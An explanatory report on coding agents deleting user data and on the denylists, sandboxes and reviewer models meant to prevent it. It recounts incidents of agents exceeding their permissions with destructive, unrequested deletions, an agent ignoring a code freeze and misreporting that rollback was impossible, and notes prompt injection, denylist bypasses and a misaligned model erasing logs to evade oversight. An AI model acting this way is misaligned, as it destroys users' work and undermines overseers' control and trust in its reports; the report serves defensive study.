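# Command Denylists and Learned Judgment: Preventing Irreversible Actions by AI Agents

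## What is an irreversible agent action, and what can stop one?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to a computer. It edits files, runs programs and calls web services itself, whereas a chatbot only returns text for the user to act on. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex often run on the programmer's own machine, with the programmer's access to shared servers and databases. Some of their actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo the effect with the means available; the standard example is deleting data that has no backup.

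Developers guard against irreversible actions with fixed controls and learned judgment. Fixed controls, such as a list of forbidden commands, apply the same rule whatever the circumstances. Learned judgment is a model's trained ability to tell from context whether an action is destructive and whether the user authorized it.

### How an agent acts

A model cannot read or change a file by itself. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, does that. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a finished reply or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to what the model has already received, and queries the model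 again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a finished reply, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then.

UT Austin's course slides *Coding agent fundamentals* divide the work among three layers. The model chooses the next step, the harness checks it against policy and routes it, and the operating system or an outside service carries it out. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs the tool, so ordinary software can always block a proposed command while it is still only text.

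That interval matters because an agent can reach so much. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command the user could run from the same terminal. It therefore has the user's permissions but lacks the user's knowledge of which server is delicate.

An agent's error can therefore do more harm than a chatbot's. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that a reader can discard a bad answer before it changes anything outside the conversation, whereas a deleted record stays deleted. They cite a failure mode catalogued by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one database record and the agent deletes the entire table. Errors also compound, because an agent that makes an unchecked assumption at its second step bases its third and fourth steps on it.

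### What makes an action irreversible

Whether an agent's action can be undone depends on what the command acts on as well as on the command itself. For example, most software teams record the history of their files with a program called Git, in which a programmer "commits" to store a snapshot of the project in that history. According to Git's *Undoing Things*, a user can almost always recover anything that is in a commit, but work that was never committed is probably gone for good. An agent that deletes a committed file therefore causes a minute's inconvenience, while the same command run on a file that the user wrote this morning and has not committed would probably destroy a morning's work.

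`git reset --hard` returns a project's files to a stored snapshot. Resetting to the latest snapshot changes nothing if there are no pending edits, but if fifty files have been edited, it wipes out the edits in all fifty. The text of the command doesn't show whether any edits will be lost. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code first runs `git status` and shows the result to the model that reviews the command, so the reviewer can tell whether there is uncommitted work. The same documentation describes a command that deletes a whole folder but uses a variable in place of the folder's name, which could refer to a scratch folder or to everything the user owns. Claude Code's reviewer blocks this command by default if nothing in the conversation it receives gives the variable a value.

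A database has no such history unless someone sets one up. Deleting a table is permanent if the database has no backup, but if it was backed up last night, the same command loses a day of records and takes some hours to repair. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before the agent edits them, which makes the edits reversible, but Anthropic notes that these checkpoints cannot cover databases, web services or deployments. Anthropic also notes in the tool's glossary that rewinding does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file, so whether a change to a file is reversible can depend on which tool the agent used.

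A reversible action can also become irreversible over time. Git keeps a log of the commits, or saved snapshots, that a user has worked from, and Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* shows how to use that log to recover lost commits. But Git's periodic cleanup removes commits that no branch leads to once they are a few months old.

An action can be irreversible without destroying anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale that the company used to grade real sessions. Zero is a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file. Seven is damage on the level of deleting rows from a live production database. Ten is company-wide irreversible harm, such as a leak of a company's entire source code. A leak is irreversible because nobody can take the copies back.

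### Why agents take dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* names four causes. (Auto mode is a setting in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place.)

One cause of irreversible actions is overeagerness, where the agent pursues the user's goal but takes a step the user did not authorize. For example, when a task fails for lack of disk space, the agent might delete a folder of old results to make room. Another cause is an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, such as deleting a database that the agent takes for a disposable test copy but that colleagues are using. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a hidden line on a web page telling it to erase the project, and the agent follows them. Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own and might, for example, erase logs to keep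 its operators from seeing its activity. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it wrote that it did not see this kind of misalignment in practice, though it evaluates every model for it.

The listed causes can overlap. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted shared branches because of "a misinterpreted instruction", which sounds like an honest mistake, but the company attributes it to overeagerness. The distinction hardly matters for prevention, because the defence is to block the action whatever its cause.

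The cause matters more for choosing a check. A planted instruction is text, so a scanner might find it. An overeager agent is harder to distinguish because its reasoning looks like ordinary problem-solving, and mostly is, until it goes beyond what the user agreed to. A misaligned model is poorly suited to checking its own actions.

### "Clean up old branches"

In one case from Anthropic's log, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch in Git is a separate line of work within a project. Users keep branches on their own machines and can also send them to a shared server, where colleagues can fetch and build on them. Branches on the server are called remote branches. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

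The user may have meant only the local ones. The request didn't say what counted as old or where to look, and the agent decided both without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) similarly warns that simple instructions like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can mask commands that lead to data loss.

Anthropic calls this deletion irreversible, which is a little strong, because people who know about it can reverse it for a while. According to Git's *Remote Branches*, deleting a remote branch basically removes a pointer from the server, and the server generally keeps the data until its next cleanup, so recovery is often easy. But the colleague who owns the branch never saw the command and may not look for the work until after the cleanup, and a single pattern can match thirty branches.

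Six things might protect the colleague's work. A denylist, which is a list of command patterns that the harness refuses to run, stops the deletion only if someone included a pattern that matches it. A permission prompt shows the command to the user, who may notice that it targets the shared server or may approve it without noticing. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the files and networks a command can reach. It stops the deletion if network access is off, which is the default that OpenAI describes for Codex, but a user who has allowed connections to the Git server has probably allowed deletions as well as uploads. The agent's training may lead it to list the branches and ask the user which ones to delete, instead of proposing the dangerous command. A reviewer model, a separate model call that allows or blocks what the agent proposes, can compare the command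 with the request and block it because the user never mentioned the shared server. A backup doesn't prevent the deletion, but if it is recent enough, someone can use it to restore the branches.

Existing tools combine several of these safeguards. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode first applies the user's rules about what to allow, ask about or deny. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, and sends everything else to the reviewer. Deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that turns off prompts.

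### Fixed controls and learned judgment

The denylist and the sandbox are fixed controls. They always produce the same result for the same command and settings, and a person can predict that result by reading the settings. The harness's part in a permission prompt is also fixed, because a rule determines when the prompt appears. A person then decides whether to allow the command.

Learned judgment covers both the agent and the reviewer. The reviewer's decision comes from a language model, which can misread a request much as the agent did. So the reviewer is not a fixed control, even though it is separate from the agent and can refuse.

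The reviewer is a model that interprets written rules, some of which resemble denylist entries. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, reproduced some of the default rules, including one named "Git Destructive" that covers deleting remote branches. The model applies this rule with the user's messages as context, so the result can vary where a pattern match would not.

Willison was unconvinced by this as a defence against prompt injection, arguing that AI-based protections are non-deterministic by nature, and preferred a sandbox that deterministically restricts files and network connections. His objection is serious against an attacker who can keep trying, but weaker in the branch case. If the user wants the agent to upload work to the shared server, the sandbox must allow access to that server, and it can't determine what the user meant by "old branches".

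A denylist doesn't account for what the user has authorized. If it forbids deleting remote branches, it will block the deletion even when the user has named three branches and asked the agent to remove exactly those. This is also a mistake, though a less harmful one than deleting branches the user wanted to keep.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

Any check, fixed or learned, has two error rates. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

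Suppose an agent proposes 1,020 actions, 20 of them dangerous. A check blocks 17 of the dangerous actions and misses 3, so its false-negative rate is 3/20, or 15%. It also blocks 10 of the 1,000 harmless actions, so its false-positive rate is 10/1,000, or 1%. Because harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones, 10 of the 27 blocks are mistaken even with this low false-positive rate.

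A stricter check might block 19 of the 20 dangerous actions and 80 of the harmless ones. The false-negative rate would fall to 5% and the false-positive rate would rise to 8%, with 70 more interruptions for two more catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the two dangerous actions were. The rates don't reflect this, because a missed deletion of a scratch file counts the same as a missed deletion of the customer database. Comparing those misses also requires knowing the blast radius, meaning everything that a single mistaken action can damage, and having some idea of whether anyone could repair the damage.

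The false-negative rate is harder to measure than the false-positive rate. Harmless actions are plentiful, but an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can add it to a test set. Anthropic evaluated its reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its own employees and 52 real overeager actions. With only 52 actions, one more miss raises the false-negative rate by about two percentage points.

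## What has gone wrong with deployed coding agents?

Most public evidence about destructive actions by deployed agents comes from people who lost data and described the loss online. They know what they asked for and what is missing, but they often have to guess what happened in between. The company behind the agent may have logs that would show this, but it also has a reputation to protect. Many users ask the agent itself to explain, and news reports tend to call its answer a confession. The model writes that answer afterwards from the record of the conversation, which includes the commands it issued. It can therefore often identify the command that did the damage, but its account of why it issued that command is harder to trust.

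### Instructions that nothing enforced

Replit hosts applications that its AI agent writes for users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application that stored business contacts. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without permission. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent still ran a command that deleted the records of more than a thousand executives and a similar number of companies from the production database, which the running application depends on.

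The agent could do this because it was working directly on the live database. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and no software enforced it. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and it worked. The agent was wrong about what mattered most to its user, which is a reason to be careful with agents' explanations in general.

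Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, and promised a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change code. The separation is a fixed control that should protect production data better than the freeze did, because an agent that ignores an instruction can then damage only the development data.

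PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026), the company had given a routine task to an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In nine seconds, the agent deleted the storage volume that held the company's records.

Jer Crane, the founder, published the agent's "written confession", as Crane called it. In it the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. It had reportedly ignored a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. The agent wrote that "you never asked me to delete anything" and that it had been trying to fix a credential mismatch, presumably a key or password that did not match what some system expected. That account would make the deletion a case of overeagerness.

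If the confession is accurate, the agent had a rule against this action, but the rule depended on the model to apply it. Accounts differ on how the agent got a credential that let it delete the volume. Whichever is correct, the credential was far too powerful for a routine task, and the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene.

The outage lasted 30 hours. Crane said that reservations from the last three months were gone, along with new customer sign-ups, which suggests that the newest available copy was about three months old. But PocketOS recovered its data two days later, so a more recent copy had probably survived. Mallett's article contains no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and the account of the agent's motive rests only on Crane and the confession. Crane also blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to production systems faster than it is building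 the safety architecture for them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the home directory

In July 2026 several developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, had deleted their data. These are the best-documented losses because OpenAI investigated them and published a cause.

Matt Shumer, founder of the startup OthersideAI, lost almost all the files on a Mac while using a coding agent. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Shumer posted a screenshot of the agent running `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files outright instead of moving them to the Trash. Shumer also acknowledged using full-access mode, in which the agent runs commands without a sandbox or permission prompts. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that when Shumer asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had noticed the deletion and stopped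 the process, but that many files were already gone. The article describes the files as unrecoverable. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contacted Shumer to offer help.

Bruno Lemos, a developer, asked the agent for a small set of test data to try out an application locally. By 鹭羽's account, the agent produced the data correctly and ran the application's tests, then began a series of data clean-ups that Lemos had not requested. These emptied the production database. In a screenshot that Ticong describes, the agent said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and they often clear the database first so that every run starts from the same state, which is harmless on a test database. Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier, so the permanent loss was probably small. *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, a news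 report on the deletions, says that Lemos was also using full-access mode.

A third developer, Joey Kudish, said the model finished the task and then started an unrequested clean-up. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the work, and the subagent began deleting files from Kudish's home directory. Kudish recovered the files from backups.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, gave the company's findings in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when Codex was in full-access mode, without the sandbox or auto review (an automatic check on high-risk actions). The model would try to override the `$HOME` variable to define a temporary directory, and then delete `$HOME` itself by what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

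`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs receive when they start. It holds the location of the user's home directory, which usually contains their documents, photos and projects. Many programs also keep their settings there. An agent can therefore test a program without disturbing the real settings by pointing `$HOME` at an empty temporary folder, running the program, and deleting the folder afterwards.

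The deletion is harmless as long as `$HOME` still refers to the temporary folder. If the variable has reverted to its usual value, the same command erases the user's files. Sottiaux's statement does not explain how the substitution fails. Perhaps the agent sets the variable in one shell session and cleans up in another, where the change no longer applies.

Two safeguards might have prevented this. OpenAI's documentation describes a local sandbox that typically confines Codex to the current workspace, and an approval policy that determines when the agent must stop and ask. A home directory normally lies outside the workspace, so the operating system would have blocked the deletion of most of it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* also quotes Sottiaux as writing that auto review checks for these high-risk actions and rejects them.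 The quoted remarks describe what the check is meant to do but include no figure for how often it succeeds.

Some users turn the sandbox off for practical reasons. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person reported losing about 240 GB from a drive. They had turned on full access, which removed the sandbox's protection, because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts.

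#### Which losses the explanation covers

Shumer's loss fits OpenAI's explanation well, since it involved full-access mode and most of a home directory. Kudish's might fit, although a bad path passed to a subagent could be a different error with the same result. Lemos's does not fit, because a mistake about a home directory would not empty a production database's tables. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the deletions "almost always" occur under the conditions Sottiaux named, but he said "most commonly", and a handful of reports cannot support a much stronger claim.

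The statement also does little to explain why the model was doing unrequested clean-ups. *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's testing, two weeks before releasing the model. In it, OpenAI warned that the model could read instructions too permissively, assuming that it may do anything the user has not clearly forbidden, and described an internal case in which the model force-deleted workspaces on virtual machines that the user had not named. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that, according to OpenAI, system prompts urging the model to be especially persistent make this worse.

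There seem to be at least two problems. The model sometimes mishandled a variable, and it was also too ready to take destructive steps that nobody had asked for. Fixing the variable mistake would not make it less ready to take those steps.

#### What OpenAI changed

Sottiaux accepted that the system should not behave this way even when a user has turned off the safeguards. He said OpenAI would update the developer message (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request), guide more users towards safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the harness. He also promised a detailed post-mortem within days.

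Later reports describe the changes more specifically, but they are second-hand. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's briefing from 20 August, cites The Decoder in reporting that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI has removed one way full-access mode could turn on unintentionally. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an unsigned digest, lists an instruction not to reuse system environment variables, stricter automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and additional reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some behaviours and penalizing others. The instruction and the checks match what Sottiaux announced. The reinforcement learning claim is plausible but relies on the digest.

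The instruction should make the model less likely to write the dangerous command, but it depends on the model following it, as the freeze at Replit did. The additional training, if it happened, could reduce unrequested clean-ups more broadly. The check on the target works even after the model has written the dangerous command, if the harness works out which folder `$HOME` refers to before allowing or blocking the command.

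It isn't clear that any of these checks on deletion commands would have saved Lemos's database. If the agent's explanation is right, it issued a command to run tests, and the test code performed the deletion. Separate development and production databases, like those Replit introduced, would guard against that kind of loss more directly.

The report about unintentional full access also matters for how much responsibility users bear. Shumer acknowledged using the mode, but if Codex could enter it without the user deliberately choosing it, other users may have unknowingly run Codex without protection.

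Complaints about Codex continued with later models. In the bug report *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger describes GPT-6 Sol wrecking a server it had been told to restart, at a cost of more than $10,000. (Systemd is the software that starts and manages a Linux machine's services, and containers are isolated packages in which programs run.) This is one user's account, but it suggests that an agent can turn a simple request into a destructive action in more ways than a patch for one variable will cover. It doesn't show that the July fixes failed, since they dealt with a different mistake.

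### The same mistake with Claude

Anthropic's models have also deleted home directories, in slightly different ways. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a December 2025 case in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders that an agent might reasonably delete, but `~/` is the shell's shorthand for the home directory. This diagnosis is more trustworthy than most confessions because Claude was reading a log that contained the command, and anyone who knows the shell can see that the command would do what Claude described.

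Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a bug report from November 2025 in which another agent, Claude Code, produced the same result. It had accidentally created a folder named with a single tilde, the same shorthand character, and later tried to delete it. The agent left out the quotation marks that would have made the shell treat the tilde as an ordinary name, so the shell replaced it with the path of the home directory before running the deletion command. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has an interest in telling such stories, but the mechanism is ordinary shell behaviour and easy to confirm.

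Tom's Hardware covered two more cases from 2026. According to *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model mistook a home directory for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a deletion whose suspected cause was a collision between variables, after an automatic switch to an older model.

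These errors closely resemble OpenAI's, so the problem is probably not limited to one company's model. Agents constantly create temporary folders that they are supposed to clean up, so they run many deletion commands. On most systems, a short symbol or variable stands for the home directory, so a small mistake in a command can delete that directory instead of a harmless target. A person who types `rm -rf` by hand can make the same mistake, but probably does so far less often because people delete fewer folders.

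Not every loss involved a slip of this kind. Docker also recounts that in early 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capital investor, used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organize a desktop. Davidov had allowed it to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, somewhere between 15,000 and 27,000 files. The limit was clear, but it was only an instruction, and the agent evidently had the technical means to delete much more than Davidov had allowed.

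How much a user gets back depends largely on where else the files were. Claude wiped Guillemot's development machine in August 2026, and the thread *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) describes the recovery. Many files were on GitHub, a service that stores copies of projects online. Others survived as fragments in session logs, temporary folders and elsewhere on the disk, and Guillemot used Codex to piece them together. Programmers' files tend to leave copies in many places, whereas a folder of family photographs may exist only once.

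### 48,000 files behind a link

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the post, which the developer has since deleted. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* draws on TechRadar's story but explains the mechanism in more detail. Both accounts therefore rely on one anonymous person, and neither the agent's task nor the number of files has independent support.

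According to SC Media UK, the user had asked the agent to repair software that analysed historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well. One job involved rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions, a Windows feature that makes the same folder accessible from a second location.

Deleting a junction can remove the link and leave the real folder alone, or it can treat the link as an ordinary folder and delete the original files inside. The agent's clean-up followed the link out of the disposable test environment and deleted live working files.

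Unlike the home-directory cases, this one did not involve a wrong path. An agent, a user or a reviewer could have read the name of the test folder, agreed that it was disposable, and approved the deletion. But the deletion affected much more than the name suggested because of how the folders were linked on the disk. Somebody would have had to inspect those links first to see the danger.

The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer could not recover its saved snapshots. Git keeps these on the same disk as the project unless someone sends a copy elsewhere. Commenters on Reddit fairly criticized the developer for having no remote backup, since a copy on another machine would have made most of this loss reversible whatever the agent did.

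SC Media UK's article does not describe the permission settings or any response from Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the user had turned off a safeguard, approved the command, or never received a prompt. The mechanism is realistic, but these gaps limit what readers can learn from the case about particular safeguards.

### How failures happen and how often

Cases like these are good evidence that a type of failure is possible. One well-documented deletion through `$HOME` is enough to show that a harness should work out what a variable refers to before it allows a deletion. The check is worthwhile whether the error occurs once in a thousand sessions or once in ten million, provided that it takes little effort and the possible loss is large.

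The cases provide very little evidence of how often agents destroy data. If users publicly reported 20 losses in a month, that would be one per 50,000 sessions if they ran a million sessions, or one per five million if they ran 100 million. Companies do not publish the number of uneventful sessions, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rate. Sottiaux said the GPT-5.6 deletions happened "extremely rarely", which may well be true, but he gave no numbers to support it.

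*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a research paper on how agents handle files, cites incident reports by number, and the numbers run past 230. The incidents include a wiped drive, destroyed personal documents and credentials leaked to attackers. A collection this large helps identify the kinds of failure that exist, but adding more reports would not show how common they are, because it would include only losses that somebody noticed and wrote up. A company that loses a database has reasons to keep quiet, and a user with good backups may not bother to complain. A founder with a large following, however, can make a single loss seem widespread.

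The missing numbers also make it hard to compare settings. Suppose that 18 of the 20 losses occurred in full-access mode. If 90% of all sessions used that mode, it would be no more dangerous than the alternatives. If only 10% did, it would be about 80 times as dangerous per session. So OpenAI's finding that most of the deletions occurred in full-access mode does not by itself show that the mode is riskier. The better argument is that a sandbox confined to the project folder would have blocked the deletion of a home directory outside it. Comparisons between companies or model versions have the same problem, since a more popular agent can generate more reports even if it is safer.

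The agent may not be responsible for every loss that users attribute to it. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* includes a report from a Mac user whose Documents folder was emptied while the sandbox was on and Codex was set to ask for approval. The session log contained no command to delete or move the folder. The Trash had changed five seconds before the app started its first conversation, when the agent had not yet run anything. The user suspected a fault in the app's setup. If so, neither a better-trained model nor a stricter check on its commands would have helped.

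## How do command lists work, and why do they leave gaps?

Most coding agents pair a denylist with an allowlist, a list of patterns for commands that the harness runs without asking. A command that matches neither list usually goes to the user for a decision, though some tools now send it to a reviewer model.

Suppose a programmer denies `git push`, which uploads work to a shared server, and allows `git status`, which only reports a project's state. The agent can check the project freely but can't upload work, and it has to ask and wait for an answer before it runs `git merge`, which is on neither list.

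### Which rule wins, and what counts as a match

A command can match several rules at once, so each tool needs an order of precedence. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules (which force a prompt), then allow rules, according to Anthropic. The first match decides the outcome, however specific the other rules are. If a company denies every command beginning with `aws`, which controls Amazon's cloud services, a user can't make an exception for the harmless command that lists stored files.

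Other tools also give deny rules priority. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains that deny rules in its Copilot command-line tool apply even when the user has turned on the option to allow everything. But tools differ in how they order the remaining rules. Docker's *Permissions* puts allow rules ahead of ask rules, so Docker's agent runs a command that matches both, whereas Claude Code would stop and ask. A user who moved the same rules from Claude Code to Docker's agent could lose a prompt without noticing.

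On machines with neither company-managed settings nor a business login, an extension that the user has installed in Claude Code can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block.

Tools also differ in how they match patterns. Claude Code compares a rule with the whole text of the command, and an asterisk stands for any text, so `rm *` matches `rm` followed by anything. Codex splits the command into words and checks whether the first ones match the rule. In an example from OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule for `gh pr view`, the command that displays a proposed code change on GitHub, matches whatever change number follows. If several rules match, Codex applies the most restrictive. These rules control only the commands that Codex runs outside its sandbox, and OpenAI still labels them experimental. Users can attach examples of commands that a rule should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks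 them when it loads the rule, which should catch some mistakes.

Agents often chain several commands on one line, so both tools try to split the line before applying the rules. In Claude Code, one denied part blocks the whole line, and the line runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed. Splitting is difficult because the harness has to interpret the text exactly as the shell will. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing this kind of software, attributes the permission layer's difficulties more to reading commands than to the rules themselves.

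### The same effect from different commands

Even a harness that reads every command perfectly would leave a gap. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) attribute this gap to rules that test how a command is written, when the user cares about what it does. Many differently written commands can have the same harmful effect, and a denylist stops only the ones its author thought to include.

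They define a deny rule *r* as a function that takes a command *c* and its arguments *a* and returns true or false. A denylist *L* blocks the command if any of its rules returns true. An operation *o* is an effect on the computer, such as deleting a particular file. It changes the state before the command, *s*, into the state afterwards, *s′* = *o*(*s*).

Now let P(*o*) be the set of all commands, with their arguments, that perform *o* on a given machine, and let B(*L*) be the set of commands that *L* blocks. In this simplified notation, a list that blocks at least one command in P(*o*) can do one of two things:

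- *L* fully blocks *o* if it blocks every command that performs it, so P(*o*) ⊆ B(*L*).
- *L* incompletely blocks *o* if it also misses at least one, so P(*o*) ⊄ B(*L*).

If five commands on a machine can delete a file and a list covers four of them, the list only partly blocks deletion. If a list covers none of the five, Chen and Lin leave it out of their count for deletion because they assume its author never meant to forbid deleting files.

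One example is a list of six rules from a public project. Each rule pairs a common command for displaying text with file names containing `.env`, which usually indicate files of passwords and other settings. The list is clearly meant to keep an agent from displaying those files, but it covers only the usual ways to display a file and leaves out others that the machine has.

### What 1,709 real lists missed

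Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from projects on GitHub, with 13,332 rules in total, or about eight per list. A thousand of the lists were for Claude Code, 573 for an open-source agent called OpenCode, and 136 for Codex. For each list, they examined seven operations on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. More lists tried to block deletion than any other operation.

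Of the lists that blocked a given operation at all, between 69.0% and 98.6% blocked it incompletely, depending on the operation. When Chen and Lin separated the lists by agent or by project popularity, the rate never fell below 44%. The most popular projects had the lowest rates for four of the seven operations, but only 11 lists came from these projects, so this is weak evidence that more prominent teams write better lists.

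These percentages are easy to misread. A list that misses one command counts as incomplete, and so does a list that misses fifty. So 98.6% is not the share of dangerous commands that get through. The number of commands that a list would have to add is more informative:

| To fully block | Fewest to add | Average | Most to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Creating a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
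| Writing to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Deleting a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copying a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Changing ownership | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Changing permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Even the most thorough list for blocking file reads missed 200 commands that could do so. Blocking deletion is more manageable, but a typical list of eight rules would still need 54 additions. Even then, the list would need updating, since any newly installed program might require another addition.

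Chen and Lin also have to infer what each list's author wanted from what the list blocks. This seems reasonable for the `.env` example but less so elsewhere. One programmer on Cursor's user forum wanted to block the forced deletion of whole folders but was happy for the agent to delete single files. Under Chen and Lin's definitions, that programmer's list would block deletion incompletely, even though it would do what the programmer intended. Some of the gaps they measured are probably deliberate too.

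#### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps. The first was that people can't list commands they have never heard of. Using installation statistics from Debian, a version of Linux, they found that less popular commands were generally more likely to be missing from the lists. But popularity made essentially no difference for deletion commands, so unfamiliarity does little to explain the gap that matters most for lost files.

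The second explanation was that authors may leave versatile commands off their lists because the agent needs them for ordinary work. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. This difference fits the explanation but doesn't show that authors left the commands out on purpose. It would probably appear anyway, since a command with more uses has more chances to do something a list was meant to forbid.

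They rejected the explanation that lists miss commands because their abilities are hidden behind an unrelated purpose. If that were right, the everyday documentation for most missed commands wouldn't mention the operation, but they found the reverse. Among commands whose short guide mentioned an operation, 40.1% could get past a list, compared with 5.7% of the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most commands whose guide doesn't mention reading or deleting files can't do either. Still, the guides for many of the missed commands do mention the operation.

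#### How far the results reach

All the tests ran on one machine, a standard Debian installation. A Mac or Windows computer has a different set of commands, and a working programmer's laptop probably has more of them. Chen and Lin also tested only files, so their results don't cover commands that delete a production database or branches on a shared server.

Within those bounds, the results are a lower limit on the number of gaps. Chen and Lin ran each command and checked its effect before counting it, so the gaps they report are real. But a language model generated the commands to test, and it may have missed some.

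The tools' developers don't dispute that command lists leave gaps. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a deny rule covers the way Claude usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, and it suspends the user's broad allow rules for these commands so that they go to the reviewer model. Anthropic acknowledges that this list is a best effort and will inevitably be incomplete. Chen and Lin found an omission in it and reported it to the company.

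### Why Cursor dropped its denylist

How much an omission matters depends on what happens to a command that matches nothing on the lists. In the three-way gate, a forgotten command goes to a person or a reviewer model. Chen and Lin doubt that this helps much when the decision falls to users, who approve 93% of the requests they see. The denylist in Cursor, the coding tool from the PocketOS case, didn't provide even this check. It was for people who wanted the agent to run commands automatically, so a dangerous command they forgot to list ran without review.

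In 2025 Backslash Research found at least four ways for a compromised agent to get past Cursor's denylist, according to Information Security Buzz. Cursor acknowledged the problem and removed the denylist in version 1.3, released that July. Its *Changelog* lists the change, made "in favor of allowlists," as a security improvement.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Nobody can write a complete list of either kind, but omissions from an allowlist do less harm. If a harmless command is missing from an allowlist, the user just gets an extra prompt, whereas a dangerous command missing from a denylist can destroy their files. However, an allowlist is only as safe as its entries, and an entry as broad as `git` also allows commands that discard work.

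The change drew a complaint from positron, who wrote in *Executes commands without permission* that version 1.3.0 had run commands and deleted a file without asking, apparently because the update had turned on automatic running. Someone replied in the thread that the denylist was being phased out, and a later reply contained an apology and a promise of a fix.

Some users, mostly unconcerned about attackers, soon asked for the denylist back. *Lack of denylist will bite someone sooner or later*, a request on Cursor's forum, argued that it is much easier to forbid two `git` commands than to list all the others as safe. It proposed checking commands against a denylist, then an allowlist, and asking the user if neither matched, which is the three-way gate that other tools use. It also asked for separate lists for each project, because a mistake inside a disposable container does far less damage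 than one on the programmer's own machine. Cursor answered that it would consider the idea.

Another request, *Huge fan of "allowlist" terminal (NOT sandbox!)*, came from someone who liked the allowlist but wanted to ban a few commands, including `git push`. With an allowlist alone, the agent could keep proposing the same unwanted command, and the user had to keep rejecting it. This user had already given the agent written rules about most of these commands, but found that the models often ignored them. That is a fair argument for a denylist, because even an incomplete one can be more useful than a complete set of written rules if the harness enforces it and the model may ignore the rules.

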